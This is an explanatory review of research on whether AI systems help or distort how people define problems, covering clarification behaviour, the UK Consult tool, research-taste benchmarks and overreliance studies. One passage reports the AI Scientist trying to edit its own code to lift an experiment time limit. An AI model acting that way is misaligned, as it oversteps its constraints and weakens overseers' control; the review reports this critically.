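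Training can also make an AI system ask more questions. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test. However, in software tasks with a simulated user, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, while the burden on the user increased.

Data from real use are more encouraging, but they measure something else. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped work on its own, 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. These percentages cover only the times the agent stopped, not the times it should have stopped and didn't. Offering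 choices also leaves some of the framing to the agent. A landlord who picks between two motors and a new control algorithm has made a real decision, but mirrors were not among the options.

### Sorting what people have said

Before anyone defines a problem, someone often has to make sense of a pile of interviews, complaints or letters. In *Who's Sense is This?*, Cheng and Houben (2026) argue that the timing of AI help in this process matters. People's understanding is vague at the start. Earlier research on groups analysing crimes found that people who saw someone else's insight too soon could fix on it without examining it properly. AI systems tend to turn vague material into clear statements within seconds, so Cheng and Houben expect people to do the same with AI output. Their position paper has no data, but the British government already uses AI at this early stage.

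The UK government runs around 500 public consultations a year, and some attract tens of thousands of replies. The government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult, which generates a list of themes for each question and then assigns the replies to those themes. The Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, developed a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute.

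Consult is best known for its use in the Independent Water Commission's review of the water sector, which received more than 50,000 responses. According to Think Digital Partners (2025), the tool grouped them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. The review informed the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The commission wrote in its interim summary that its staff had used an AI tool to support them "in identifying key themes", so the tool helped identify the themes as well as sort responses into them.

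Suppose someone wrote to the Commission that their bill had gone up again and there was still sewage on the beach. The reply could count as a complaint about prices, pollution, company profits or weak regulation. If the list of themes contains only the first two, the reply will strengthen the case for lower bills and cleaner water, but nobody will count it as a criticism of the regulator.

The evaluations of Consult are fairly good as far as they go:

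- For a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, the *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) gives an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. This score combines how many of the tool's labels were right with how many of the right labels it found. If the tool and the reviewers each assigned 100 labels and 76 of them matched, the score would be 0.76. The two rankings of themes were nearly identical.
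- Reviewers of the Scottish replies left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The median review time was 23 seconds, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*.
- For a consultation on health and disability benefits, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) had 125 people review 87,738 responses. Consult's sorting was closer to the reviewers' sorting than the reviewers' was to one another's.
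- In the water review, Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55% of the time.

The two percentages in the water figures measure different things, so the tool's higher score isn't a clear win. MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025) reports that the government counted agreement with "one or both" of the expert groups. Consult therefore had two chances to match, while each human team had one. A tool that copied the first team would score 100% on this measure, despite agreeing with the second team only 55% of the time.

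A more general limit of these figures is that they mostly test the sorting. A reviewer who checks whether a reply belongs under "safety" takes the list of themes as given. The tool could score well with a list that left out something important, because no reply would carry the missing label and no reviewer would mark the omission as an error. A better test of the framing would have a second team draw up its own themes without seeing the tool's, and then compare the two lists. The low agreement between the human teams suggests that those lists might differ quite a lot, with or without AI.

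### Proposing the research question

In 2024 the company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a system it said could carry out every step of research, starting with the ideas. Passi and Singh recount that experiments ran past their time limit in testing, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster. The system treated the time limit as an obstacle to remove, although it was a condition of the problem.

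To judge claims that an AI system has chosen a research question, it helps to have a scale. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose one for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression:

- **F-0, human-formulated.** A person gives the AI system a theorem, conjecture or other target that is specific enough for it to look for a solution.
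- **F-1, AI-refined.** A person supplies a field, a broad aim or a first question, and the AI system proposes a subproblem, conjecture or reformulation that materially changes the direction of the research.
- **F-2, AI-originated.** With only broad guidance about the field, the AI system identifies a question and gives a substantial account of why it is new and important, before anyone selects it for further work.

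Restating a person's problem, producing a close variant of it, or adding a justification afterwards does not count as F-2. Design researchers make a similar distinction between rephrasing and reframing.

Tian and Narayanan then classified 24 AI-assisted results, all of them as F-0. They conclude that AI is mainly changing how researchers solve problems, and that it is still unclear whether it will also substantially influence how they formulate them.

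The newest cases in their table support this. The oldest case, from April 2025, used a language model to propose small programs, which a conventional evaluator then ranked. Five papers date from October 2026, and four of those used GPT-6 models. In two of the five, AI systems helped disprove a 2004 conjecture about sending data through networks, using a different counterexample in each. In another, GPT-6 Astra proposed an argument about codes for data storage, produced the supporting certificates and drafted the paper. AI systems did much more of the solving in these newer cases than in the oldest, but people still supplied the question every time.

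The count of 24 out of 24 calls for caution. The sample comes from one branch of mathematics, and many of the results settle conjectures that already had names, which makes them F-0 almost automatically. Tian and Narayanan relied on public descriptions and used AI systems to help propose the classifications. They also note that authors may be unwilling to disclose that an AI system thought of the question.

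Some cases also come close to F-1. One group showed that a 1979 formula for sending data to two receivers, known as Marton's inner bound, is not always the best possible. The search began with a suggestion from the mathematician Chandra Nair and moved through several AI-assisted stages, from restricted versions of the claim to the unrestricted one. In two other papers, AI systems helped formulate and refine intermediate lemmas. Tian and Narayanan class all three as F-0, presumably because the main question stayed the same. Their conclusion therefore holds for well-defined mathematical problems up to October 2026. It is weaker evidence about fields where researchers develop the question as they work. Researchers have only begun to test how well AI systems judge which questions are worth pursuing.

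### How visible the framing is

Framing is easiest to see when a person has asked for it. The landlord who asks for five definitions of the elevator problem can compare them and reject them all. But the landlord doesn't see the frames the system left out, and the five definitions may seem more varied than they are if all of them are about speed.

A proposed research question is also plainly visible to the researcher, who has to decide whether to spend months on it. Readers of the finished paper see only the final question, so unless the authors describe how they arrived at it, nobody else can tell F-0 from F-2.

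Anyone can read a list of themes, but the list is misleading because it looks like a description of what the public said rather than a choice about how to divide it up. Nesta, a British innovation charity, ran 18 sessions on Consult with 144 members of the public. Most were comfortable with the tool because it handled a small part of the process, had human oversight and made no decisions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also says that Consult makes no policy decisions. The participants and DSIT are right about that, but a list of themes influences what ministers think they need to decide.

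The framing is hardest to see when an agent fills a gap in a request, because the person did not ask it to frame the problem and receives finished work. When Wen and colleagues removed all the important details from their research questions, the agents showed no sign of noticing the gaps in 48% to 93% of runs. Even when an agent states its assumptions, the person still has to read them and recognise any that are wrong.

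In theory the person could look through the agent's records, but those records can be long. Passi and Singh argue that overseeing an agent takes knowledge, observation and control, as well as the chance to intervene in time. They describe Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two cities where US presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering, and someone who wanted to check how they had understood the question would have had to read 7,230 words.

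## Do AI systems help people define problems better?

It is unclear whether a landlord who asks a chatbot what is really wrong with the elevator will define the problem better than they would have alone. The main experiment on this question found no improvement, but it used a model from 2024 and could easily have missed a small effect. AI systems have since become much better at solving problems, but in a 2026 test of judging which research proposals were worth pursuing, nearly all of them scored close to chance.

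### The case for help

The case for using AI to help define problems starts from human limits. Herbert Simon argued that people have "bounded rationality", meaning they can take in only so much information and compare only so many options. They therefore tend to "satisfice", or accept the first option that is good enough. In *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, Sabbah and Li (2025) argue that people often settle for the first problem definition that looks workable, and prefer a familiar problem to an uncertain one that may matter more. Organisations make this worse by rushing to solutions.

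A language model can process thousands of complaints and offer a dozen definitions within minutes, so it could widen the search at little cost. Sabbah and Li don't want it to decide, however. They warn that models invent facts, repeat biases from their training data and tend to give only a few options when someone asks for many. They also think models are better at describing a situation than at working out what it means to the people in it, which those people partly settle by talking to one another. Their Augmented Problem-Finding framework therefore gives both sides a role at every step:

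| Step | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Scans text, images and sound continuously | Search too, led by curiosity and observation |
| Spot a problem | Points out trends and flags possible problems | Question the system and decide whether the problem is worth solving |
| Frame it | Suggests frames and comments on the final definition | Rebuild, reframe and refine the problem |
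| Test the definition | Simulates how the people affected might react | Run the simulations, check assumptions and choose the final definition |

Sabbah and Li illustrate the framework with TaskFlow, an invented company whose productivity app is losing users. OpenAI's o3-mini model identifies three possible problems: a cluttered interface, too little personalisation and poor links to other tools. The team picks the first one on the list, which Sabbah and Li note may itself be satisficing. After a few rounds with the model, the team reframes clutter as mental effort. The team then asks the model to frame the next most important problem and to invent 30 typical users. In a simulation the team runs, those users prefer the frame about poor links to other tools.

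The example shows how the steps fit together, but also a weakness in the last one. The same model proposed the frames, invented the users and produced their reactions. If it had missed a reason people were leaving, the simulated users would probably have missed it too. Sabbah and Li rightly say that simulations are a quick approximation and don't replace feedback from real customers.

Sabbah and Li's other example is a real problem that Kees Dorst analysed, the violence in Kings Cross, a nightlife district in Sydney. Designers came to see the district as something like a music festival, and the measures that followed included transport, public infrastructure and entertainment. When Sabbah and Li described the problem to o3-mini and repeatedly asked for new perspectives, it offered, in turn, "complex urban dynamics", "socio-environmental interactions", a view based on media narratives, and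 a "dynamic urban laboratory". It reached the idea of managing the district like an event only after they told it to think of a music festival.

This is one conversation with one model, and matching the designers' answer is a demanding test, since another frame might have worked as well. But most of the model's suggestions seem too general to change what anyone would do on a Friday night. Sabbah and Li conclude that the human contribution was pivotal. Their paper is conceptual, and its claim that collaboration will produce more creative solutions is a proposition for others to test.

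### Could a model have questioned the cockpit door?

Fischer raises a similar possibility about the locked cockpit door that kept a Germanwings captain out in 2015. The committees that set the rules for cockpit doors after 2001 included security specialists, engineers and regulators but had too little expertise in aviation psychology and crew welfare. A language model could have drawn on incident databases, psychiatric research and histories of pilot suicide in other countries. Fischer suggests it might have prompted the committees to consider mental health screening or a rule that two people must always be in the cockpit.

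The suggestion is plausible because the missing knowledge existed and mostly needed to reach the committee. However, one of Fischer's proposed prompts, "prevent unauthorized entry to the cockpit", already contains the frame that failed. A model that followed it closely would have designed a better lock. Someone would have had to ask a wider question, such as how a passenger plane could end up without a competent pilot at the controls, and a committee able to ask that might have needed less help.

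The idea is also difficult to test now. Current models have learned from text written after the crash, so a model that mentions a suicidal co-pilot may only be repeating what became known in 2015. A fair test would need a model trained on nothing later than 2002. Even then, the risk might appear midway down a long list, and the committee would have to decide how seriously to take it. Fischer himself accepts that the evidence from practice is less encouraging than the theory, and cites the experiment by Shin and colleagues.

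### The experiment with designers

Shin and colleagues recruited 456 people through two crowdsourcing platforms in August 2024 and analysed the work of 280. Participants came from fields such as product design, architecture and fashion, and 76% had more than three years of design experience. Each received one of three problems: older delivery drivers who cause more accidents but need the work, smokers who drop cigarette butts despite having smoking booths, or a growing office where colleagues can no longer agree on where to have lunch.

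The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four ways of working:

- **No AI.** Participants reframed the problem by themselves.
- **Direct.** They pressed a button and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, produced alternative frames.
- **Structured.** GPT-4o went through Dorst's nine steps, and participants could see and regenerate the results of each step, such as a list of the people involved and what they cared about.
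- **Free-form.** They used ChatGPT however they liked, with the same model.

Each participant had to write two frames and then choose a favourite. They filled in a template from Dorst's work: if the problem of *X* is approached as if it were *Y*, then the direction of solutions could be *Z*. The template stopped good writers from gaining an edge through style. One participant approached the lunch problem as turning the group's decision into a game, with points for trying new places. Another proposed a rota. The raters considered both useful but only the game novel.

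Fifteen participants who had done well in a quiz about reframing rated the frames for novelty and usefulness without knowing how each was produced. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference on either measure, either between people without AI and everyone who used it or among all four groups. The structured process took longest, averaging 28 minutes compared with 23 minutes without AI, but its frames scored no better.

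The participants nevertheless felt that the AI had helped. On a standard scale for creativity tools, the three AI conditions scored between 61 and 65, which the scale's developers count as good support. Their sense of control over the work did not fall significantly, although one person in the structured group wrote that there seemed "no point in my trying to solve the problem at all". A designer who judges such a tool by how helpful users find it could therefore easily overestimate what it adds.

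Of the 218 people who used AI, 93 reported difficulty building on its ideas. The most common complaint, from 31 of them, was that the ideas were not novel. One participant working on the lunch problem said the model's suggestions were practical but didn't reflect why the lunches mattered, including the need to keep them casual and spontaneous.

### What a null result can tell us

The paper's title says there is "no evidence" that language models are useful in reframing. The conclusion in its abstract is stronger, that "there is no benefit to using LLMs in problem reframing". The title is the better summary, because finding no significant difference between two groups doesn't show that they are equal. A real difference may be too small for the experiment to detect.

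Shin and colleagues calculated that their sample gave them a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, conventionally about half a standard deviation, which makes a large benefit from GPT-4o unlikely. But with 62 people working alone and 218 using AI, a standard power calculation gives only about a 28% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. An improvement of that size could still be worthwhile for a tool that costs almost nothing to use. The researchers tested only for a difference between the groups. To show that the groups were equivalent, they would have had to set the smallest difference that mattered and then rule out anything larger.

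The ratings add further uncertainty. Fifteen raters reviewed 36 frames each, giving 540 ratings for 280 frames, or fewer than two per frame on average. People often disagree about what counts as a novel frame, and with so few ratings per frame, one generous or harsh rater could have changed a score considerably. This noise doesn't favour either side, but it makes a real difference harder to detect.

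The exclusions could have biased the comparison. Shin and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks, used the wrong format or spent less than ten minutes on the task. They also removed people in the AI groups who had not used the AI, a rule that could not apply to the group without AI. These rules are sensible for crowdsourced work, but together they removed 176 people, or 39% of those recruited. The final groups ranged from 58 people in the free-form condition to 88 in the structured one. If all the groups started with about 114 people, the group without AI lost 46% of its members and the structured group lost 23%.

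If most of those who left the no-AI group were careless, the people who remained may have been unusually diligent, which would hide a benefit from AI. Removing people who ignored the AI may also have removed some confident designers who would have done well anyway. The group sizes do not show which effect was larger. The researchers found that quiz scores were balanced across the final groups, which is some reassurance.

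### Did AI widen the gap between experts and novices?

Shin and colleagues gave participants five multiple-choice questions about reframing and classed the 79 who answered at least three correctly as experts and the other 201 as novices. The experiment's positive finding was that, among people who used AI, the experts' frames were 12.54% more novel than the novices' (*p* = 0.01). The gap was largest in the free-form condition, at 20.84%, but it was not statistically significant there (*p* = 0.06). Experts who used AI also felt more in control than novices did, especially in the structured condition, where the difference was 15.69% (*p* = 0.02). Usefulness did not differ significantly between the two groups.

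The researchers found no significant gap in novelty between experts and novices who worked without AI, and concluded that AI had increased the gap. That conclusion is weaker than it looks because the same gap would have been much harder to detect in the group without AI, which had only 18 experts and 44 novices, compared with 61 experts and 157 novices in the AI groups. Among AI users, the test statistic for novelty was 2.70, above the 1.96 needed for significance. With the smaller numbers, a gap of the same size would be expected to produce a statistic of about 1.45, which is not significant.

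To show that the gap grew, the researchers would need to compare the two gaps directly with an interaction test, but they report none. The data fit their explanation that experts filter and develop the model's suggestions while novices accept them. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that people who understand reframing produce more novel frames with or without AI. Other research that Shin and colleagues cite found that AI helped less creative writers more than creative ones, so there is no consistent pattern across studies to support the claim.

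Shin and colleagues used a quiz to identify experts because long experience doesn't guarantee that a designer understands reframing. That seems right, but some of the results are odd. The five people who answered every question correctly averaged three years' experience, while those with two correct answers, who counted as novices, averaged nearly nine. The quiz marks "defining a new problem by uncovering the root cause" as an incorrect description of reframing. This fits the theory, since a search for causes can stay inside the old frame, but a good designer might well disagree. The raters came from the same high-scoring group, so they may have preferred frames by people who shared their idea of what reframing is.

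### Would a newer model do better?

GPT-4o is more than two years old, so we can reasonably expect newer models to do somewhat better. Participants complained about repetitive and unoriginal ideas, which a stronger model might well avoid. Combining the free-form and structured conditions, so that the model leads a designer through the steps in conversation, could also help. Shin and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

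Other causes of the result have little to do with the model's strength. The model was given only one paragraph about an office lunch. It could not observe the lunch or find out who had stopped coming, and a better model would have had the same limitation. Shin and colleagues point out that reframing in practice includes gathering details about the people involved and negotiating with a team over the course of a project. Their experiment covers about 20 to 30 minutes of that process.

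Newer models also don't improve evenly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one user's judgement, backed by a collection of other people's reactions, and it doesn't directly address reframing. But it suggests we can't assume that a model that has improved at mathematics has improved equally at defining problems.

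### Asking the same question 25 times

Defining a problem includes deciding whose interests count, and a model's answer to that question can be compared with a list. In *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, Ofsa and Topcu (2025) used a NASA student design challenge for a crewed mission to Ceres, a dwarf planet in the asteroid belt. They listed 12 stakeholders, meaning the people, organisations, systems and conditions the mission would have to consider. Then they gave ChatGPT-3.5 the same request in 25 separate conversations.

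On average, the model found 6.76 of the 12 and named another 4.80 that were too specific for this stage, such as a particular laboratory that would matter only once someone had chosen a design. Plainly wrong answers were rare, at one in every five conversations. The number of correct answers was fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 1.56, but the answers themselves varied between conversations. Every list included NASA's administration and mission operations. The mission crew, who would spend up to five years in space, appeared only about half the time, and the model often confused them with the committee that selects astronauts.

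Most people ask only once, so they get just one of the possible lists. An engineer whose list left out the crew would not know that another conversation might have included them. Asking several times and combining the lists is an easy way to reduce such omissions, but it also collects more of the over-specific entries, which someone then has to sort out.

Generating more lists doesn't help with something the model always leaves out. None of the 25 lists included the environment in which the spacecraft would operate, even though the prompt said that a stakeholder could be an environmental factor. The model also consistently missed the US government, which would pay for the mission. Ofsa and Topcu suspect that the model left out the environment because it repeated a common human mistake, since many engineers think of stakeholders only as people and organisations. If so, the model missed the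 same thing as the people it was meant to help, which is where a second opinion would be most useful.

ChatGPT-3.5 was already an old model when the paper appeared, and its successors would probably identify more of the stakeholders on the list. Two researchers wrote the list, and many people would object to calling radiation a stakeholder. No human engineers did the same task, so it is unclear whether 6.76 out of 12 is poor or normal for a first attempt.

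### Researchers' own questions

The designers in Shin and colleagues' experiment worked on someone else's problem, whereas the seven research students in *What makes LLM-generated Answers Valuable for Research Problem Reframing?* (Sood, Wan and colleagues, 2026) worked on their own research problems. The students spent over an hour taking notes on papers they had already read, and each wrote down three open questions from their work. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, then produced 27 answers for each student. It based a third of the answers on the question and a short description of the student's interests. For another third, it also drew on the student's notes and papers. For the final third, it used the same notes and papers but worked through four of Dorst's steps before answering.

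Each student chose nine interesting answers, 63 in all. If the method made no difference, each of the three methods would account for about 21. The version based on Dorst's steps produced 29, and the others 17 each. It also produced 11 of the 21 answers that students ranked in their top three. Giving the model more background did not help by itself, but combining it with a structured process may have. With only seven students, this is weak evidence at best.

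The study's most useful part is its distinction between two kinds of interesting answer. "Reinforcing" answers clarified something the student already half believed and made them feel they were on the right track. "Reorienting" answers taught them something new, challenged their thinking or linked the problem to something they had not considered. For example, a statistics student discovered a measure that might suit their data. Five of the seven students said their favourite answers had made them rethink their questions to some extent.

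Only reorienting answers are likely to change a frame. A reinforcing answer may be as welcome or more so, but it could leave the student more attached to the original question. Sood and colleagues measured interest because people don't pursue answers that bore them. Interest is closer to the helpfulness scores in the designers' experiment than to the quality ratings, and people in that experiment felt helped without producing better frames. The students also had to pick nine answers even if they liked fewer. One student, who worked with theoretical and philosophical papers, liked only five and lowered their standard to reach nine. Sood and colleagues did not follow the students to see whether any of them changed direction, and they had no comparison group working without AI.

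### Judging what is worth working on

"Research taste" is the judgement that researchers use when there is no obvious right choice. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested part of it in much newer models by asking them to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Ten experienced researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a single researcher, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The best model, Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model did so 41% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would agree 77% of the time.

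Each model's score on this test has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 did narrowly better than chance. The results for all the other models were compatible with guessing, including those for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With more reasoning, Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

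A low score on *TASTE* doesn't prove that a model has bad judgement. The score measures agreement with researchers' opinions about research that nobody has carried out, so a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which more discussion may never settle.

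In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors distinguishes taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify, and says it is unclear whether progress on one test of the hard-to-verify kind would carry over to others. Developers can train a model on tasks with measurable results, but they have much less to train on when even experts can barely agree.

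Only part of research taste concerns framing. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing the problem to pursue, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it. Choosing an efficient experiment is mostly tactical. It resembles framing in that the researcher decides what to look at and which explanation to test next, but someone else has already decided what the task is and what counts as progress. In the elevator building, a system with excellent tactical taste would quickly find out whether the motor or the control algorithm was causing the delay, but it would have no reason to ask whether the tenants were bored.

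*TASTE* comes closer to framing, since each proposal includes a problem, a research question and a planned result, and the judge has to decide which proposal is more worthwhile. The models still only choose between definitions and do not write their own, but one of their errors is especially relevant. The proposals responded to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that current tests would miss. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to concentrate on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still did. When two proposals responded to the same question, the models based their stated reasons on that question in 42% of cases, compared with 5% when the proposals responded to different questions.

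The models' accuracy on pairs that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues hid the question. This figure is rough because there were only 18 such pairs. But we would expect systems trained to follow instructions to be swayed by the question they are given, and this is a serious weakness in an adviser who helps define problems. A landlord who asks how to speed up the elevator needs an adviser who can recognize when a proposal fully answers the question but is still the wrong thing to do.

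### Better than whom?

Whether AI "helps" also depends on the comparison. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. For instance, if a model reads scans more accurately than a doctor, a doctor who sometimes overrules it may make fewer mistakes than before but still more than the model would have made alone.

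In the meta-analysis, human-AI combinations showed performance losses when people had to decide between options, and did significantly better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image. Defining a problem involves both, because someone has to come up with possible frames and then choose one. The results therefore give some reason to hope that AI can add to the possible frames, and some reason to worry about what happens when people choose among them. They are not conclusive on either point for framing, because the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly before people used large language models, and only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

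In this research, AI assistance usually improves on people working alone, so the designers' null result is slightly surprising. Shin and colleagues also did not have raters judge GPT-4o's frames without a designer first choosing or editing them. The ratings therefore can't show whether the designers improved some mediocre suggestions or passed over the best ones.

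## Why do people adopt a problem definition that an AI system offers?

People probably adopt problem definitions from AI systems for the same reasons they accept answers from them. The first account they see anchors them, finished text looks as if someone has already done the thinking, checking takes effort, and people often doubt their own knowledge. But most of the evidence comes from questions with right answers, where researchers can count mistakes. It is much harder to tell whether someone has adopted a problem definition too readily, because researchers have no correct definition to compare it with.

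### Measuring overreliance

When a question has a right answer, researchers usually measure overreliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses this definition and defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. But this count doesn't distinguish people who gave up a right answer from people who had already reached the same wrong answer before seeing the advice. To tell them apart, researchers must compare people's answers before and after the advice, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also discusses.

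The count also penalises bad luck. Following a system that is right nine times out of ten is sensible, even on the tenth occasion. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance as a probability:

γ = Pr(*a* = *m* | *m* ≠ *h*)

Here *h* is the answer the person would give alone, *m* is the machine's answer and *a* is the final answer. The reliance level γ is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the machine's answer. People overrely if their γ is higher than that of an ideal decision-maker, who has the same information and always picks whichever answer has the better expected result.

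Suppose a person and a machine disagree on ten questions. The machine is right on six and the person on four, and there is enough information to tell which is which. The ideal γ is 60%, because the person should follow the machine on six of the ten questions. Someone who follows it eight times overrelies on it and will get at least two questions wrong. Someone who follows it six times has the ideal γ but may still follow it on the wrong questions. If the machine is wrong on two of those six, this person must also have rejected two of its right answers, which makes four mistakes.

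Guo and colleagues use "reliance loss" for what people lose by following an AI system too often or too seldom, and "discrimination loss" for what they lose by following it on the wrong occasions. They reanalysed an earlier experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. People had followed the AI system too often, but they lost little by doing so. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would not have helped much.

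### Measuring influence on a frame

Researchers could also estimate γ for frames by asking people to write down what they think the problem is, showing them a different frame and counting how many switch. But they could not calculate the ideal γ, which requires a score for every possible answer. Switches would also be hard to count because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, accept-or-reject measures suit systems that predict a single label, whereas people often adopt part of a frame and change the rest.

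Researchers can measure how much an AI system's proposal changes which frame people choose. In an invented example, forty people read about the slow elevator and write down what they think the problem is. Six (15%) say that the wait is boring. An AI system then proposes that frame to all forty, and 22 (55%) choose it, a shift of 40 percentage points. Some people might have changed their minds just by thinking about the problem again, so another forty people answer twice without seeing the proposal. If six people in this control group choose the frame both times, the proposal probably caused the whole shift in the first group.

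This 40-point shift shows influence, but not yet overreliance. The proposal led at least 16 people to a better frame if the tenants really are bored, but away from the real danger if the motor is about to fail and strand someone between floors. To show overreliance, the researchers would need separate evidence that people would have done better by using their own judgement or checking further. Blind ratings of the frames or trials of the solutions might provide it.

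Researchers could also vary the proposal at random. If people adopt poor frames as often as good ones, they are not judging the frames on their merits. The Anthropic experiment with expert analysts comes close to this test. It randomly assigned which outcome measure the agent favoured, so the merits of the measure can't explain why 92% of the analysts agreed with it. The result would be less worrying if the measures were about equally good.

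In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) compared people's written answers with an AI suggestion, measuring how many words they shared and how similar they were in structure, meaning and sentiment. People who write about the same subject share some words anyway, so the researchers also compared the suggestion with answers from people who had never seen it.

Such measures can detect influence that people don't notice in themselves, but they don't identify frames reliably. "The elevator is slow" and "the elevator feels slow" share most of their words, but the first suggests installing a new motor and the second suggests putting up mirrors. "The wait is boring" and "people in the lobby have nothing to do" express the same frame with almost no words in common.

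### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person gives a tool a task, such as a sum, but continues to direct the reasoning.

Researchers tested this with questions based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a classic question from that test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

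In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions. A randomly chosen third worked alone, and the others could consult GPT-4o whenever they wanted. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, and briefly explain each answer.

People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to the model got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the model's answers were wrong.

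The 79.8% figure overstates the model's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of by themselves, and people working alone got more than half of their answers wrong. Shaw and Nave did not record what participants thought before consulting the model, so some who "followed" it may already have made the same mistake. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is still substantial.

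### Anchoring

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI summary has more influence when people see it first. They asked 278 people in the United States to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after seeing the seller's description. They rated it again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers edited Amazon's summaries to create a positive and a negative version of each.

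The summaries had much more influence when they came before the reviews. In the study's statistical model, a summary shown first moved the average participant's opinion about 0.9 points towards its verdict, compared with about 0.4 points for one shown after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When a summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

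Participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases. People who say that an AI system's account of a problem made little difference to them may therefore be wrong.

The experiment resembles framing in that there is no correct opinion of a product such as a dog leash. But the positive and negative summaries of a product covered the same features, so the experiment tested only whether a summary changes people's opinion of the product. It could not show whether people stop thinking about a feature, such as battery life, when the summary omits it, which would be closer to framing.

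The order effect still matters for consultation tools such as Consult, because an official who reads the tool's themes before any of the replies is like a shopper who sees the summary first. But every shopper in the experiment went on to read the reviews, which could correct a first impression, while an official with 50,000 replies may read hardly any of them.

### Finished-looking answers

Language models write fluently even when they have little information. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who searched with a language model tended to accept the first answer they received. It also describes a study in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) argue that polished output encourages people to consume it when they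 should be shaping it. Their study involved only six designers.

Welzel and Vincent's experiment allows a rough comparison between finished and unfinished help. They asked 47 people to read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks, one with AI assistance. The assistance was a complete answer for the analytical task and a list of points with a proposed structure for the creative task.

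With the complete answer on screen, word overlap between people's writing and the AI text rose from 0.104 to 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the list of points, it rose only from 0.082 to 0.087, which was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that people adopt finished text more readily, but the tasks also differed, and people may borrow less when they write creatively.

The participants' own accounts are more relevant to framing. Of the 37 who said they used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction, while 10 mentioned its wording. A list of points may therefore influence what people write about without showing much in their wording. Welzel and Vincent accept that people could rely too much on an AI system's ideas whatever form the help takes.

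### The effort of checking

People are more willing to check an answer when checking is easy or worth the effort. Welzel and Vincent summarise research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that people relied less on an AI system when checking its recommendation took less effort than solving the problem themselves.

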